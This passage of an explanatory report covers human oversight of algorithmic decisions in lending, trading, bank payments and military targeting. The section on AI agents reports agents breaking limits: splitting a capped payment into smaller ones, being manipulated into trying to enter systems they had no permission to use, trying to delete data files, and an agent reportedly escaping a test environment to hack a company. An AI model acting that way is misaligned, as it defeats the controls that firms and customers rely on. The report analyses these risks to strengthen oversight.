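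The underwriters did especially badly where the lender's rules gave them a reason to make risky loans. For high-risk borrowers, a loan worth more than 125% of the car's value needed an exception and a higher rate. Underwriters were bidding against other lenders, and they could still win a risky loan at a good price if it was just under that limit. After three years, the machine's loans just under the limit had a default rate eight percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans.

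The published version of *Rise of the Machines* (2025) reports that people performed about as well as the machine on simple, low-risk loans but fell behind as loans became riskier and more complex, even though human judgment is often thought to matter most in complicated cases. The lender bought its loans from car dealerships, so the underwriters probably had little soft information to help them make up the difference. The experiment compared people with software, and it doesn't show how the underwriters would have done if they had started from the machine's recommendation.

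### How pay changes the use of discretion

A loan officer can have useful information but be paid in a way that encourages ignoring it. In 2005, the American bank that Agarwal and Ben-David studied moved about half of the small-business loan officers in its New England division from a fixed salary to 80% of that salary plus a bonus. Half of the bonus formula depended on the amount lent, and a quarter each on the number of loans and the speed of decisions. The bank chose the officers by which of two old personnel computer systems held their records, which was unrelated to their performance.

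Officers on the new scheme made 31% more loans, and their loans were 15% larger. Their default rate rose by 24%. The researchers detected no increase in applications, and the approved borrowers' records looked no worse than before. The most likely explanation is that officers had stopped acting on bad impressions. An officer on a salary might refuse a loan to an applicant who had good accounts but gave evasive answers in the interview, while an officer on a bonus had a reason to approve it.

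This misuse is hard to detect because an officer who ignores a bad impression agrees with the file, leaving no override to investigate. The bank excluded officers from the bonus if reviewers found more than 5% of their approvals unsatisfactory, but this didn't prevent the rise in defaults, presumably because reviewers could only judge what was in the file. The bank's credit model also became poor at predicting which of these officers' loans would fail, especially among loans larger than those used to build it. A lender that changes how it pays its staff may therefore need to retest its credit model.

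The Chinese lender moved in the other direction in July 2024, when it began to give the default rate of an officer's past loans as much weight in evaluations as the number of approvals. Chen and colleagues found that officers then made better use of what they learned about family support and business prospects, and that hometown ties no longer significantly reduced profit. But falling behind colleagues, algorithm aversion and fatigue all did more harm than before. With more at stake, officers seem to have worked harder but also trusted their own judgment more, including where the AI's was better. The new evaluations may not explain all of the change, because there was no comparison group and the company separated its lending and sales departments at about the same time.

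### Is the extra trust in a human adviser deserved?

A person's involvement can also change how customers respond to advice. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) describe a two-part experiment they ran with a large German savings bank in 2021. They trained a neural network to predict which personal loans would default, to help customers decide which ones to invest in. Twenty-seven bankers each assessed ten loans, then saw the AI's risk rating and gave a final recommendation. The bankers agreed with the AI's recommendation in 70% of cases. Their final advice was three percentage points less accurate than the AI's. That difference could be due to chance, but with so few bankers, the experiment can't rule out a modest loss of quality.

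In the second part, customers at two branches decided whether to invest €100 in each of ten loans, before and after receiving advice. The researchers analysed 130 customers' choices. Customers who were told that the advice came from a banker working with AI followed it 15.5 percentage points more often than those who were told that it came from AI alone. On the four loans where both sources gave identical advice, the first group followed it 79% of the time and the second group 68%. A third group received the banker's advice without being told about the AI and followed it about as often as those who knew, which gives a bank little reason to hide its use of AI.

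The quality of the advice did not justify this extra trust. The bankers saw the same seven facts as the AI and never spoke to the borrowers, so they had no soft information to add. In an online follow-up experiment, Yang and colleagues told both groups that the advice they received was right about 70% of the time. People relied more on the banker mainly because a human adviser made them feel more comfortable, particularly when they were unsure.

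The customers still benefited, because both sources were right on seven of the ten loans and customers would otherwise have ignored more of their advice. The only choices were to invest or not, so a customer who rejects advice that is right 70% of the time will be right only 30% of the time. If the extra advice that customers followed was as accurate as the rest, following 15.5 more recommendations in every 100 produced 15.5 × (0.7 − 0.3), or about six more correct decisions. If the advice had been right only 40% of the time, following the same number of extra recommendations would have produced about three more mistakes.

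Yang and colleagues give a similar warning about unreliable AI. Sales commissions add to the danger because they give advisers a motive to exploit the trust that a human presence creates. One sound reason for customers to prefer a human adviser is that they can ask a person questions and complain to them. But if a banker signs the software's advice without checking it, the signature is no evidence that the advice is good.

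### Why lending looks better for discretion than bail

Most of the bail judges in the studies of risk scores made worse decisions when they overruled an algorithm, but lenders with more discretion often improved their results. Part of this difference comes from what the researchers compared. The slider experiment compared two groups of people who both used the model, and the profit comparison in China relied on a hypothetical. In the American car lender's direct comparison, the machine did better than the underwriters, much as algorithms did better in the simulations of bail decisions.

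The two settings also differ in the choices available and in what counts as success. A loan officer can change the amount, rate or term, and so has many ways to improve slightly on a recommendation, while the court in Dane County mostly chose between two options. A lender that measures profit counts a wrongly refused applicant only as lost income, if at all. Züger and colleagues point out that a good credit decision should be lawful and free of discrimination as well as profitable. These aims don't always conflict. A study of microloans on Lu's research page found that human evaluators favoured women, and estimated that removing this bias would have increased both fairness and profit.

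Incentives and feedback probably help lenders too. A supplier that extends credit to a customer who doesn't pay loses its own money and may find out within a month. A judge is likely to be criticised for releasing someone who commits a crime, but not for detaining someone who would have caused no trouble. Still, lenders don't learn whether the people they refused would have repaid, and bonuses can cancel out the advantage of having money at stake. None of the lending experiments tested whether the overrides were better because of quick feedback.

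The best-supported explanation is that loan officers and advisers have private information. The slider helped only with customers about whom little was public, and the Chinese officers added more when their notes contained information the AI lacked. Those officers also had half an hour with each applicant, far longer than a typical bail hearing in Dane County.

That advantage may not last. Chen and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to recognise topics such as family support in the officers' notes. A lender could do the same and feed the results into its next scoring model, and today's much stronger language models could also conduct the interview. Officers would then be worth consulting only if they found out something the models had missed.

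Language models are also making some soft information less reliable. In another experiment described on Lu's research page, 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 microloan applications, some of which applicants had written with a language model's help. When 15–30% of the applications had been written this way, evaluators approved more of the qualified borrowers, and defaults did not rise. At 60–75%, the applications were so alike that they no longer helped evaluators tell good borrowers from bad. The evaluators put in less effort, approved fewer loans and made worse decisions. A loan officer who still treats a well-written account of a business as evidence about the applicant may override a sound score for a bad reason.

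## Who is in charge when software trades or pays on its own?

Trading software can produce orders faster than a person can check them. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the UK's banks and large investment firms, describes what went wrong at Citigroup's London brokerage on 2 May 2022. A trading system there took in 284 large share orders in about six seconds. A person checking each order for five seconds would have needed almost 24 minutes, and the software was about to divide the orders into many smaller ones.

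When software trades or pays faster than people can review its actions, requiring a person to approve each one either removes the speed the firm wanted from automation or leads people to click approve without reading. Firms instead have people decide in advance what the software may do, and give someone the means to stop it.

### Limits, warnings and off-switches

Trading firms use hard and soft blocks to limit orders. A hard block stops any order that crosses a threshold. The trader who entered the order cannot override the block, so the decision belongs to whoever set the threshold, perhaps months earlier. A soft block produces a warning that the trader can dismiss, which leaves the decision with the trader.

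A desk may have good reasons to sell $150 million of shares at once, so a hard block at $100 million would stop legitimate business. A warning is a reasonable compromise for orders of that size, but not for an order to sell $444 billion of shares in a morning, which no desk has a good reason to place. A firm can set its soft block fairly low, set its hard block well above anything it would ever intend to trade, and require a colleague's approval for orders in between.

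Limits catch only the kinds of mistake that somebody foresaw, so firms also monitor trading as it happens and keep a kill switch, which cancels all of a system's outstanding orders at once. EU rules on algorithmic trading have required a kill switch since 2018. But the people monitoring the software have little real authority if they can't see what is going wrong or can't act before most of the damage is done.

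### Citigroup's $444 billion order

All of these controls mattered in the Citigroup case, which lasted about 15 minutes. On a UK bank holiday, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk from a client's trade. A tool for building baskets of shares was unavailable, so the trader typed the order directly into the order system. The screen had separate fields for the value in dollars and the number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. At more than $7,600 a unit, the order came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

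The trader did check the size of the order, but used a field that multiplied the number of units by the previous day's closing price. Because the price feed was down, the system used a default price of −1, so the field showed minus 58 million, which looked like the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total.

At 08:56 a window appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The PRA found that 65 were hard blocks and the rest soft blocks, all in a single list. One soft block was designed to catch this kind of mistake by warning about any basket worth more than $100 million. But without price data, it could only report that the system had no value for the basket, and that message was at the bottom of the list. The trader dismissed all the soft blocks.

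The amounts in the table come from the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), except for the $7 billion and the $26 billion, which follow by subtraction.

| Step | Amount stopped | Amount still going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks in the order system | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| A second window shows a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicks "OK" | None | $196 billion |
| The trading system blocks seven orders on arrival | $7 billion | $189 billion |
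| Automatic controls suspend 242 orders during trading | $163 billion | About $26 billion |
| The trader cancels the order at 09:10 | The remainder | None, but the system has sold $1.4 billion of shares |

Automatic controls stopped $255 billion, and the remaining $189 billion reached the trading algorithm. The algorithm limited the damage because it was designed to sell the shares gradually over the day. Even so, an index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

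Two teams should have raised the alarm. The staff on the desk that normally watched the firm's own orders were on leave, and the colleague covering for them escalated none of the 284 alerts about oversized orders. The covering desk noticed that share prices were falling and searched the newswires for the cause. The second team's software filtered out nearly all the alerts it received, and the team sent its email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

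The trader found the mistake by chance at 09:07, while checking whether a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. The firm's books should have shown a bet of about $1.1 billion on rising prices, but they showed an $800 million bet on falling prices, which was growing quickly. This check worked because the trader had an independent idea of what the books should show. The check before the order had only repeated the number the trader had just typed.

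### Who was really in control?

A person formally approved this order twice, but neither approval stopped any of it. Automatic controls stopped or suspended more than 90%. Human oversight still helped, because a person ended the incident by looking at the firm's whole position. The same person had failed to stop the order when asked to click through warnings about individual orders.

The regulators blamed the firm's controls more than the typing error. The London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket, although Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013. The firm had a hard block on the value of each stock in a basket, but it was set at $2 billion and only later cut to $250 million. The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling.

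Limits can also become less effective over time. One control at Citigroup suspended trading in a stock whose price had moved by 5% since the order arrived. When the pandemic made markets more volatile in March 2020, staff raised the threshold to 15%, and nobody reviewed it again until after the incident. The PRA found that traders elsewhere in the firm changed one trading limit 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the approval required by firm policy. Because traders could move this limit themselves, it was in effect a soft block.

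### Knight Capital could not find the fault

Unlike Citigroup's trader, staff at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, did not know which order to cancel on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the day's events in its 2013 order settling the case against the firm.

Knight had just installed new software for sending orders to exchanges, but a technician failed to copy it to one of eight servers. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on an old function. On the server without the update, the setting switched that function on again, and it kept sending orders because it had no way to detect that the customers' orders had already been filled. In 45 minutes, the software made more than four million trades in response to 212 customer orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

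Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once the unwanted trades began, staff could not tell what was causing them. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which reactivated the old function there too.

Staff can only switch off a faulty component if they know which one it is. Shutting down everything requires no diagnosis, but they may hesitate because a false alarm is also expensive. Knight was losing about $10 million a minute, so its staff would have had to notice the problem and stop the right software within 30 seconds to keep the loss below $5 million.

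An automatic limit on the firm's total position would not have required anyone to react quickly. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but it had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. Knight paid a $12 million penalty.

Both cases involved rule-based software, which followed instructions programmers had written in advance. The evidence about blocks, warnings and monitoring applies well to AI agents, because a hard block on a payment works the same way whatever sends the payment. But neither case can show how an agent behaves when a limit prevents an action it is trying to take.

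### What AI agents do in banks and payments

Major banks increasingly use agents in fraud detection and payment processing, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. Customer service and back-office work are other common uses. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its June 2026 consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, found banks more cautious about using any kind of AI for core financial decisions in customer-facing business, partly because the results can be hard to explain.

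Feedbagel's news summary *FSB calls for safeguards on autonomous AI agents in financial sector* reports that 52% of financial-sector respondents use agentic AI. The industry survey in the Mills Review, which also counted pilots, found a similar share. Neither figure shows how much authority the agents have, because a bank counts as a user whether its agent drafts replies to complaints or sends money.

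Some of an AI agent's actions are much harder to undo than others. Staff can release a payment that the agent wrongly holds, although the delay may hurt a customer who is waiting for wages. If the agent sends money to a fraudster, the bank may never get it back. A bank could sensibly let the agent hold payments on its own but require staff approval before it releases a large one.

Payment companies are also building ways for agents to shop. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, a customer who is present approves the final basket. A customer who will be absent can sign a mandate with conditions such as a maximum price, and the agent may buy without further approval when an offer meets them. If the customer asks for "a hotel in Rome under £150" but forgets to give the dates, the agent may stay within the price limit and still make a useless booking.

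Agents also need different limits from rule-based software, because they can look for other ways to reach a goal. Suppose a company caps each payment at £200 and tells its agent to settle a £600 invoice. Rule-based software would normally report an error, but an agent might send three payments of £200. A cap on the daily total would prevent this if the payment system enforces it. If the cap is only an instruction to the agent, the agent could misread or disregard it and the payments would still go through.

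Agents have already tried to go beyond their permissions. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes tests at a large life insurer in which people could manipulate agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. Outside finance, The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A bank that relies on an agent to respect its limits takes a risk it could avoid by withholding passwords and permissions the agent doesn't need.

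### The Financial Stability Board's final report

The FSB's final report, published on 15 October 2026, sets out 12 voluntary practices for financial institutions. Under these practices, firms should establish clear responsibilities for AI and its risks, and human supervision should be proportionate to the risk, complexity and autonomy of each application. A small firm with low-risk uses can apply fewer of the practices.

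The June draft warned that agents could depart from a firm's intentions before staff noticed or could intervene, and it urged firms to set clear boundaries, according to The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. The final report goes further and, according to The Express Tribune, calls for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses and clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval.

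Suppose an agent pays 2,000 invoices a day for a company. It can pay known suppliers up to £1,000 each on its own, but a person must approve larger sums, new suppliers and changed bank details. If 2% of the invoices need approval, the person has 40 payments to check. At three minutes each, that takes two hours, compared with 100 hours for all 2,000.

The payment system should apply these triggers, since an agent fooled by a fake invoice may see no reason to ask for help. Somebody also has to spot-check the other 1,960 payments for types of fraud the triggers don't cover.

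The FSB also dropped a draft guideline that recommended treating AI as "synthetic employees". It now tells firms that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. This change is sensible because a manager who tells an employee to reduce the number of overdue invoices can assume that the employee won't do it by changing the due dates. With an agent, the manager has to forbid that and test whether the rule works. An agent also has no salary or career to lose, so the manager can't rely on the usual reasons staff follow instructions.

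Human reviewers can't watch everything a large number of agents do. According to The Asian Banker, the June draft pointed banks towards using AI to monitor AI for this reason. A monitoring system can keep up with the agents, but it may share their blind spots. It can also miss important warnings, and Citigroup's monitoring software discarded most of the alerts that mattered. A monitor is more useful if it can suspend an agent by itself and leave a person to decide whether to restart it.

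In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Risk.net, May 2026), executives from the Bank of England and the FSB say that checking individual outputs is an inadequate way to control generative AI. They want firms to allocate responsibility for the integrity of the whole process. The FSB's later call for approval triggers is compatible with this view. Approval can work at a few high-stakes points, as long as somebody also answers for the choice of those points and for everything that happens between them.

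### The manager who has to answer

In the UK, the person responsible is often a named senior manager. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other financial firms since 2019, regulators approve the people in a firm's most senior roles. Each has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager personally, but only if it shows that the manager failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position to prevent or stop the breach.

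This "reasonable steps" test concerns what the manager did, so a bad result alone doesn't prove a failure. In 2023, the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620. TSB had moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many then could not use their accounts properly. The PRA found that Abarca had not done enough to make sure the system's supplier was ready. TSB's software was conventional, but a bank that rents an AI agent relies on its supplier in the same way, and a manager who accepts the supplier's assurances without testing them could face a similar finding.

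The Mills Review's favourable verdict on the regime stops at the consultant role, so the harder cases are those in which people only approve key steps or observe. When employees make the decisions, a manager can show that they were trained, that someone reviewed their work and that the firm dealt with their mistakes. When an agent acts and people only approve, the manager may have thousands of recorded approvals to show, but two recorded approvals did not stop Citigroup's order. When people only observe, there are no individual human decisions to show.

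A manager in that position has to rely on steps taken before the agent acted. Suppose a bank's agent sends £2 million to fraudsters overnight. The manager would have a good defence if she had capped the agent's total payments, had specialists try to trick it before launch, and made sure someone on the night shift could stop it and knew when to do so. Her defence would be poor if the bank had no cap and the alerts went to an inbox nobody read until morning. In either case, she would need to know what the model could do, but not how it works internally.

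However, the test is weaker when the technology is new, because what counts as reasonable depends partly on what was foreseeable and on what other competent managers do. If no one could have predicted an agent's behaviour, customers may lose their money even though the manager took every reasonable step. If most banks have weak controls, a manager with equally weak ones can more easily call them reasonable. The FSB's practices are voluntary, but they could help because a manager who ignored them would have to explain why.

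Managers have also asked for a clearer idea of what regulators expect. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee called on the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much assurance senior managers need about the systems they answer for. Managers already know that they remain responsible, so useful guidance would have to add detail, such as whether a bank may let an agent make irreversible payments without approval and how often someone must test the off-switch.

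### Two American approaches

American bank regulators, by contrast, left generative and agentic AI out of SR 26-2, a 2026 guidance letter on how banks should manage the risks of their models. One argument for the exclusion is that agents need a different kind of testing. Banks usually test a credit model by comparing its predictions with what borrowers later did, but an agent may take twenty actions to complete one task, and a bank has to judge the whole sequence as well as the result. Another argument is that detailed rules for testing agents could be out of date within months.

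The guidance excludes agents, but banks must still operate safely when they use them. An agent might obtain a credit score, decide which documents to request and then offer the applicant a loan. The guidance covers the conventional model that calculates the score but not the agent, even though the agent may have more influence on what happens to the applicant.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms, warned in its oversight report for 2026 that AI agents may act without human approval or go beyond the authority that the user meant to give them. It also noted that agents' decisions can be hard to trace when they involve many steps. It suggested that firms consider where a person should be involved, track what agents do and restrict the actions they can take.

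These are suggestions, but FINRA's existing supervision rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. They require a brokerage firm to assign each type of business to a qualified supervisor, so an American broker whose agent places unauthorised trades may also have to explain who was supervising it. That supervisor will need a record of what the agent did and why it was allowed to. A list of approvals would not be enough, since the most important decision may have been to let the agent trade without asking.

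## Who decides on a strike when AI proposes the target?

Armed forces use AI in attacks in two ways. A decision-support system proposes targets, and a person decides whether to strike them. Software that ranks a thousand buildings for attack, for example, is decision support if an officer approves each strike. An autonomous weapon, once someone has switched it on, selects and attacks targets without a person choosing each one, as the Phalanx gun does in its automatic mode.

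The line between software that proposes targets and a weapon that selects them can be thin in practice. Suppose an officer approves every target the software proposes and spends ten seconds on each. Formally, the officer selects the targets, but the result would be almost the same if the software sent its list straight to the missiles. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) observes that people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. The definition matters because the most specific rules apply only to weapons.

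### From a list of targets to a strike

The best-known example of decision support is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir makes for the US military. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) traces it to a 2017 project that used computer vision to sort through drone footage. Palantir later extended it to combine many kinds of data and recommend actions, and Anthropic's language model Claude became part of it in late 2024. US forces relied on Maven in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

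The table sets Klare's account of the software against the usual steps of a planned strike.

| Step | What Maven can do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Set objectives | – | Commanders decide what the attacks should achieve |
| Find targets | Combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture | Analysts judge what is at each site |
| Nominate and rank | Lists targets by type, such as missile batteries or senior commanders, and ranks them by importance | Officers review the proposed targets |
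| Match a weapon | Suggests which unit should strike, from what direction and with what munitions | Commanders choose an option |
| Approve | Shows the target and the options on one screen | An officer authorises the strike |
| Strike | – | Crews launch the weapons |
| Assess damage | Reviews damage reports and produces a new target list within minutes | Officers decide whether to strike again |

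Software now does part of the work at nearly every step except setting the objectives and firing. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that commanders once had to consult eight or nine systems and can now go from identifying a target to acting on it in one. This saves time and avoids copying errors. But each handover between the old systems may have given someone a chance to notice a mistake.

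The officer who authorises the strike is an approver, in Feng and colleagues' terms. Like a loan officer who sees two options on the screen, this officer may never consider an option the software left out, such as waiting until night, when the offices next door are empty.

Damage assessment can also make a wrong identification harder to discover. A report may confirm that a missile destroyed the intended building without showing whether the building was a military target. If analysts mistook a clinic for a command post, the system could log the strike as a success and move on to the next target.

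### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of civilians in war, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) notes that the duty is also part of customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have ratified the treaty.

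"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, which depends on the information, time and technical means available. A commander who orders a distant strike usually has to rely on intelligence from others, but must still assess how reliable it is.

The duty extends to decision support because it falls on the people who plan and decide, whatever tools they use. Völkerrechtsblog argues that commanders must therefore check the reliability of the AI system as well as the target, and that a human decision-maker is not enough if poorly tested software has filtered everything that person sees. This is a sensible reading, but a commander in the field can't test a language model. The institution that buys the system has to do most of that work, and should then tell commanders about known weaknesses, such as map data that may be out of date.

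Faster software can leave people less time to check each target, but it can also make checks feasible that used to take too long. If a system can compare every proposed target with last week's satellite images in seconds, a force has little excuse for skipping the comparison. Time pressure is also a weaker excuse when the attacker chose the pace. A crew under missile attack has no time to investigate, but planners who want to bomb a building that has stood for twenty years can usually wait for a new photograph.

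### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" leaves open

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) revised in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Semi-autonomous weapons, such as a cruise missile sent to a fixed location, attack only targets that an operator has selected.

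US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons, and senior officials must review most proposed ones before development and again before use. Operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attacks, such as Phalanx, are exempt from that review. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot.

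The phrase about human judgment did not change in 2023. According to CNAS (2023), an American think tank, it has been central to the US position in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for leaving it ambiguous, and the Arms Control Association pointed out that the new text doesn't define "appropriate".

The department could have set minimum requirements for each kind of use while keeping its wording flexible. There is a case for flexibility, because the right amount of judgment for a ship's defences would be far too little for a planned strike on a city. But without minimum requirements, an officer who is unhappy with a two-minute review has no standard to cite.

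The directive has a larger gap on decision support. It applies only to weapon systems, and Maven doesn't fire anything, so the directive appears not to cover it. It does cover the missile, but classifies it as semi-autonomous because an operator selected the target. That definition applies whether the operator studied the site for a day or clicked on the software's first suggestion.

The Department of Defense partly fills the gap by also expecting systems that use AI to follow the ethical principles for AI it adopted in 2020. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) traced an imaginary AI programme through the department's process for buying software to see how such expectations work in practice. They found the controls on human oversight scattered across supplementary documents instead of built into the paperwork that programmes must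 complete, so each office has to interpret them for itself. Two offices could therefore buy similar targeting software and give its users quite different powers to question it.

### British plans and the UN talks

Britain is also trying to speed up its targeting. The 2025 Strategic Defence Review promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027 to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the armed forces. British policy rejects weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement appropriate to the context. That standard is about as open to interpretation as the American one.

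In *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) raises concerns about human control in Britain's plans and criticises the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. The lack of records is a problem even for people who support the plans, because without them the ministry can't show that new software has reduced the number of civilians harmed.

International rules are unlikely to settle these questions soon. On 21 November 2026, a conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating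 one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law covers the technology.

Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) how the proposal became weaker. It began as a plan to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock on the last morning, it had become a plan to "negotiate" an "instrument" that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia still objected, and by half past three the delegates had changed "negotiate" to "elaborate" and deleted the prohibitions and restrictions.

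A group of government experts will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference defended this as a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the result and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control.

Even a binding treaty on autonomous weapons might do little about systems like Maven. UN guidance defines these weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, and an officer's click counts as intervention. States that want to regulate decision support would have to widen the talks or agree separate rules, for example on how officers must check targets that software proposes.

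### When a supplier sets limits

Armed forces also share authority with the companies that supply their AI. A supplier can refuse to let its model do certain kinds of work, but it can't order or cancel a strike. It is a little like a bank manager who sets a hard block on payments and takes no part in individual transactions.

Anthropic signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The company sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to be able to use it for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

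Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a timeline based on the court's opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on 26 February. On 3 March he formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", and the department then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

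The government relied on two legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found one unlawful. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The majority in the two-to-one ruling found ample support for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems posed a security risk.

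Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request appeared to be still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government.

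Anthropic's two limits did not rule out using Claude to help propose targets for people to approve, and US forces reportedly used it that way in Iran. The dispute was instead about who may set limits beyond what the law requires. One argument for leaving that choice to the state is that voters can remove a government but not a company's management. An argument against is that "all lawful uses" protects people only as well as the law does, and American policy permits autonomous weapons under vague conditions. Someone could also believe that the state should set the limits and still doubt that a company deserves a security designation for refusing the state's terms.

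Wei and Shu (2026) argue in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* that suppliers can influence military decisions even without a dispute. A company might update or withdraw its model, and users may be unable to find out why the model refused a request. For example, if an update makes a model slightly more likely to label warehouses as weapons stores, officers will see different targets although nobody in the armed forces chose the change.

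Wei and Shu's remedy is to make models replaceable. The state would own the software that assigns tasks to models, enforces limits, keeps records and requires human approval, so it could swap one company's model for another's. They did not test this proposal. A new model would make different mistakes, so officers would have to learn when to doubt it. Whether or not models are replaceable, armed forces would need to keep the kind of records Wei and Shu propose to investigate a wrong strike.

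### The case for faster decisions

The argument for speed is strongest in defence. A missile flying at 300 metres a second that comes into view 15 kilometres from a ship will arrive in 50 seconds. If ten come at once, a crew that discusses each one will lose the ship.

Speed can help attackers too. A mobile missile launcher may fire and drive away before analysts have compared reports from several systems. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the region, said that AI tools let leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Klare reports that officials also valued the ability to keep striking before Iran could rebuild what it had lost. The argument for speed doesn't apply to every target, since most buildings will still be there the next day.

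Software might also make fewer errors than tired people. An analyst near the end of a night shift may miss a playground in the four-hundredth image, while software applies the same test to every image. It can search more sources than a person has time to open. But published figures on the Iran campaign mostly count targets struck, so they can't show how many targets the software or its users misidentified.

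A lower error rate may not mean fewer wrong strikes, because faster targeting also allows more strikes. If a force attacks 50 targets a day and 4% are wrong, it makes two mistakes a day. If software halves the error rate to 2% but helps the force attack 500 targets a day, it makes ten. Supporters of the software could reply that a more intense campaign may end sooner, so a fair comparison has to count mistakes over the whole war.

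### When approval stops being judgment

Critics worry that people will approve targets too quickly to judge them. Witnesses told a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-supported decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British research institute, fears that approval could become "a mere formality" because of automation bias. Critics of Israel's target lists in Gaza have raised the same objection.

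The White House reported more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the Iran war, or about 340 a day. One officer approving them all in a 12-hour shift would have about two minutes for each, but 40 officers splitting them would have nearly an hour and a half. Some targets may also have been on file for years before the war. The public therefore can't tell from the total whether the reviews were careless. They would also need to know how many people reviewed the targets and what those people did in the time they had.

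More time helps only if reviewers have evidence that the software did not use. If Maven and the officer rely on the same outdated database, the officer can study the entry for an hour and still approve the wrong building. Investigators' early findings on the US strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran, point to outdated intelligence of this kind. A useful review would check the target against a source that was not used to nominate it, such as a recent image or a call to someone who knows the area.

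Officers also need to be able to reject a target without being punished. An officer who rejects a suspected missile launcher will look reckless if it later kills American soldiers, while one who approves the strike can cite the system's ranking if the target turns out to be a lorry. Judges face a similar imbalance when they see a high risk score.

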